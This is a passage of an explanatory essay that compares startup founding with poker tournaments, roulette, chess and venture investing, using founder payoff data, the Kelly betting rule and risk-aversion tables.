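Azevedo and colleagues updated this work with data on about 96,000 companies founded between 1987 and 2021. Founders received an average of $7.2 million after tax, in 2025 dollars, but 84% received nothing. Among the rest, the median was $5.6 million and the average was $45.6 million. The top 2% of all founders received 80% of the money, and the other 98% averaged about $1.5 million each.

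The 84% of founders without a payoff fall into two groups. In 74% of cases the founders as a group got nothing, either because the company failed or because its investors, who have first claim on the money, took the whole sale price. In the other 26%, each founder had a 38% chance of having left without any recorded shares. That leaves 0.26 × 0.62, or 16%, with a payoff. The true share may be higher, because some founders who leave early sell their shares privately. Most of Facebook's founders left before it went public, and all of them became rich. The true share could also be lower, because databases of startups tend to miss failures.

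Prizes this unequal also undermine the square-root law, which assumes that results have a finite variance. Azevedo and colleagues estimate that, among companies worth more than $1 billion when they were sold or listed, the share worth more than *V* is roughly proportional to *V*^(−1.18), so doubling *V* leaves about 44% as many companies. If that pattern continued without limit, the variance would be infinite, and the typical error in an average of *n* results would shrink in proportion to *n*^(−0.15) instead of *n*^(−0.5). Halving the error would then take about 94 times as many companies instead of four times as many. This overstates the problem, because no company can grow without limit, but an investor's average return will still depend heavily on whether the portfolio happens to include one of the very largest companies.

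### Odds that nobody knows

A roulette player can calculate the exact chance of every result. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader, coined the term "ludic fallacy" for treating real uncertainty as if its odds could be calculated in the same way. In *The Ludic Fallacy, or the Uncertainty of the Nerd*, a draft chapter of his book *The Black Swan*, he imagines telling two people that a coin is fair and has just landed heads 99 times in a row. An engineer says the chance of tails next time is one half. A street-smart dealer says it is no more than 1%, because the coin must be loaded. The engineer is correct if the coin is fair, as the question states, but the dealer's answer would be better if a real coin had landed heads that many times.

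Taleb's other example is a Las Vegas casino that spent heavily on watching for cheats. Its worst losses and near misses had nothing to do with gambling. A tiger mauled the star of its main show, costing the casino about $100 million. A contractor tried to blow up the building, an employee hid tax forms for years instead of sending them, and the owner took money from the casino to ransom his kidnapped daughter. Taleb estimates that such events outweighed the gambling risks by nearly 1,000 to 1, though he gives few figures to support this and includes disasters that didn't happen. The examples still illustrate his point that a business can know the exact odds of its games without knowing its main risks.

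Poker involves more uncertainty than roulette but less than business. Poker players know the deck and the rules, but they have to guess how their opponents will play. For founders, the rules may also change. An Indian company could have run an excellent online rummy site for years before India's 2025 online gaming law prohibited its business.

Founders can still use base rates. West recommends reference-class forecasting, which means finding similar companies and checking how often they succeeded. He dropped his own first idea, software for predicting faults in computer code, because similar tools had existed for years and few people relied on them. But a founder has to define the class by what she can know in advance, and West fails to do this when he discusses Amazon. He asks what share of frugal founders have billion-dollar companies, then asks the same about founders whose industries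 took off. The second group is the problem, because nobody can tell beforehand whether an industry will take off.

### Early wins and new money

A founder or investor who wins early may get better offers afterwards, while winning a poker hand doesn't improve the cards a player is dealt next. Poker has only a weak equivalent, in that a player with a large stack of chips is harder to knock out of a tournament.

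Poker also creates no money. The players' combined result is zero before the house takes its rake and negative afterwards, so a player can profit only by being better than her opponents. A startup can make something worth more to customers than it costs to produce, so the average founder can gain.

Kerr and colleagues followed companies that received venture capital between 1986 and 1997. By 2007, 75% had closed, but the survivors employed 3.64 times as many people as the whole group had at the start. Among similar new firms without venture capital, 66% had closed, and the survivors employed 0.67 times as many people as their group had at the start. Venture capitalists may have picked companies that would have grown anyway, and some of the workers probably came from rivals. Even so, the total money at a poker table could not more than triple while most of the players went broke, as employment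 did in the venture-backed group while most of the companies closed.

### Why a tournament is the closer model

A founder usually can't leave whenever she likes, as a cash-game poker player can. Her years of lower salary are like a tournament entry fee, and her shares are hard to sell before the company is acquired or goes public. Most founders get no payout, like most entrants in the World Series of Poker.

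Venture capital, like a tournament, can reward people for taking a risk that lowers the average payoff. Kerr and colleagues describe the usual contract, which lets investors either take back what they put in or exchange their claim for ordinary shares. Suppose investors have put in $20 million and can exchange their claim for half the company. The founders can accept a certain sale for $20 million, or carry on with a 10% chance of a sale for $120 million and a 90% chance of nothing. Carrying on is worth only $12 million on average, but the founders do better by choosing it. The investors would take all $20 million from the certain sale, while carrying on gives the founders a 10% chance of $60 million, or $6 million on average. Someone far behind in a forecasting contest with a single prize has the same reason to make extreme predictions.

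Startups differ from poker tournaments in other ways too. A tournament's prizes come out of the entry fees, and the organisers publish them in advance. Skilled players also entered an average of 12 World Series of Poker events in one summer, more than twice the number of companies a founder might complete in a lifetime.

### How much to stake

A player with an edge can still go broke by betting too much. The Kelly rule sets the size of the bet that makes a bankroll grow fastest in the long run. MacKay explains that Bernoulli discovered it first and J. L. Kelly of Bell Labs rediscovered it in the 1950s. If a player wins even-money bets with probability *p* and stakes a fraction *f* of her bankroll each time, then *N* bets with the expected number of wins multiply it by

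(1 + *f*)^(*Np*) × (1 − *f*)^(*N*(1 − *p*)).

This is largest when *f* = 2*p* − 1. The bettor who wins 52% of the time should therefore stake 4% of what she has. For a bet that pays a profit of *b* times the stake, the same calculation gives

*f* = *p* − (1 − *p*)/*b*.

A venture with a 5% chance of returning 30 times the stake, and otherwise nothing, returns 1.5 times the stake on average, which is an excellent edge. The profit from a success is 29 times the stake, so the Kelly fraction is 0.05 − 0.95/29, or 1.7%. The table shows the results of staking different fractions of one's wealth on each venture in a long sequence.

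| Share of wealth staked | Wealth after a success | Wealth after a failure | Long-run growth per venture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | × 1.29 | × 0.99 | +0.32% |
| 1.7% | × 1.50 | × 0.98 | +0.38% |
| 5% | × 2.45 | × 0.95 | −0.39% |
| 10% | × 3.90 | × 0.90 | −3.2% |
| 50% | × 15.50 | × 0.50 | −41% |

Raising the stake always improves the average result. Someone who stakes half her wealth each time gains an average of 25% per venture, but that average comes from a tiny number of people who have several successes, while almost everyone else is ruined.

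MacKay warns that the rule is risky for anyone who overestimates her edge, and says many bettors therefore stake only part of the Kelly fraction. If the true chance of success in the example is 4% instead of 5%, the venture still returns 1.2 times the stake on average. But someone who stakes 1.7% of her money each time will slowly lose it. Founders can't come close to telling a 4% chance from a 5% one.

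### The same venture for different people

A founder can't put just 1.7% of her working life into a company, but she isn't staking everything either, because she draws some salary and can look for a job if the company fails. Azevedo and colleagues account for this by asking how large a pay cut a person should accept to become a founder. On average, a year of work as a founder adds about $463,000 to the expected payoff. How much that is worth to a person depends on her risk aversion. If her risk aversion is 0, only the average matters. If it is 1, each doubling of spending is equally valuable, as in the Kelly rule. If it is 2, she is more cautious still.

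The table is for someone who has $1 million in savings and could earn $194,126 a year after tax in an ordinary job. The last column assumes a startup salary of $111,220, a pay cut of about $83,000.

| Risk aversion | Largest yearly pay cut worth accepting | Value of the whole venture to this person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $462,719 | +$3.3 million |
| 0.9 | $57,947 | −$0.3 million |
| 2 | $23,731 | −$0.7 million |

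The company is worth millions to a person who cares only about the average payoff, but has negative value to a moderately cautious person. Hall and Woodward's earlier estimates for the last two rows were higher, at +$0.9 million and +$0.2 million. Azevedo and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to their more recent data.

An investor can get closer to the average return by holding many companies, while each founder has only one. If the imaginary ventures from the Kelly example succeed or fail independently, an investor with equal stakes in 20 of them has a 64% chance of a profit, compared with 5% for a single venture. With 100 ventures, the chance is 74%. A pension fund that puts a small share of its money into several venture funds can survive the bad cases.

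Shulman's article was for people who want to give their earnings away, who have a different reason to care about the average. He writes that a tenth car adds little to its owner's life, but a tenth vaccinated child benefits about as much as the first. If one donor's startup fails and another's succeeds, the charity still gets its money. Such a donor should treat the money she plans to give away, but not the money she lives on, almost as in the first row of the table.

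This argument depends on the largest payoffs. Without the top 2% of founders, who receive 80% of the total, the expected gain falls from $463,000 a year to about $93,000, barely more than the $83,000 pay cut. A donor with little chance of joining that 2% would do about as well by keeping her job and giving from her salary. So would a donor with a very well-paid job, since giving up an after-tax salary of $1.13 million costs more than the average founder gains. Shulman's advice to look for predictors before starting therefore matters more to donors than his comparison with poker might suggest, because they need to know their chance of exceptional success, not just modest success.

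### Six activities compared

The figures for founding and venture investing in this table come from American companies backed by venture capital. Most small businesses don't have such investors or such large potential payoffs.

| Activity | Source of chance | Number of rounds | Payoff shape | Feedback | Evidence of skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Who plays White, and players' uneven form | Hundreds or thousands of games | Win, draw or loss | Clear after each game, and players can analyse every move | Strong: a player one standard deviation better scores 73% per game |
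| Roulette | The wheel, with known odds | About 50 spins an hour | Fixed payouts and a small average loss | Immediate, but with nothing to learn | None |
| Cash poker | The cards, from a known deck | 60 to 80 hands an hour at one online table | Frequent wins and losses that add up to less than zero after rake | Fast but noisy | Good over a long record: a strong professional needs about 78,000 hands to be 95% likely to be ahead |
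| Tournament poker | The cards, from a known deck | Dozens or hundreds of tournaments a year | Nothing for about nine in ten, and a few large prizes | Noisy, because most good entries also lose | Good for groups, weak for one player over a season |
| Founding | Customers, rivals, technology and finance, with unknown odds | About five companies in a career | Nothing for 84%, and 80% of the money for the top 2% | Takes years, and nobody can replay the decision | Moderate for groups: 30% success after an earlier success, 21% for new founders |
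| Venture investing | The same, with many companies rising and falling together | About 18 companies per fund, and a new fund every three to five years | Losses on more than half of companies, and about half the proceeds from 6% of them | Takes up to ten years per fund | Some persistence between funds, but an investor needs 25 or more to identify a top firm |
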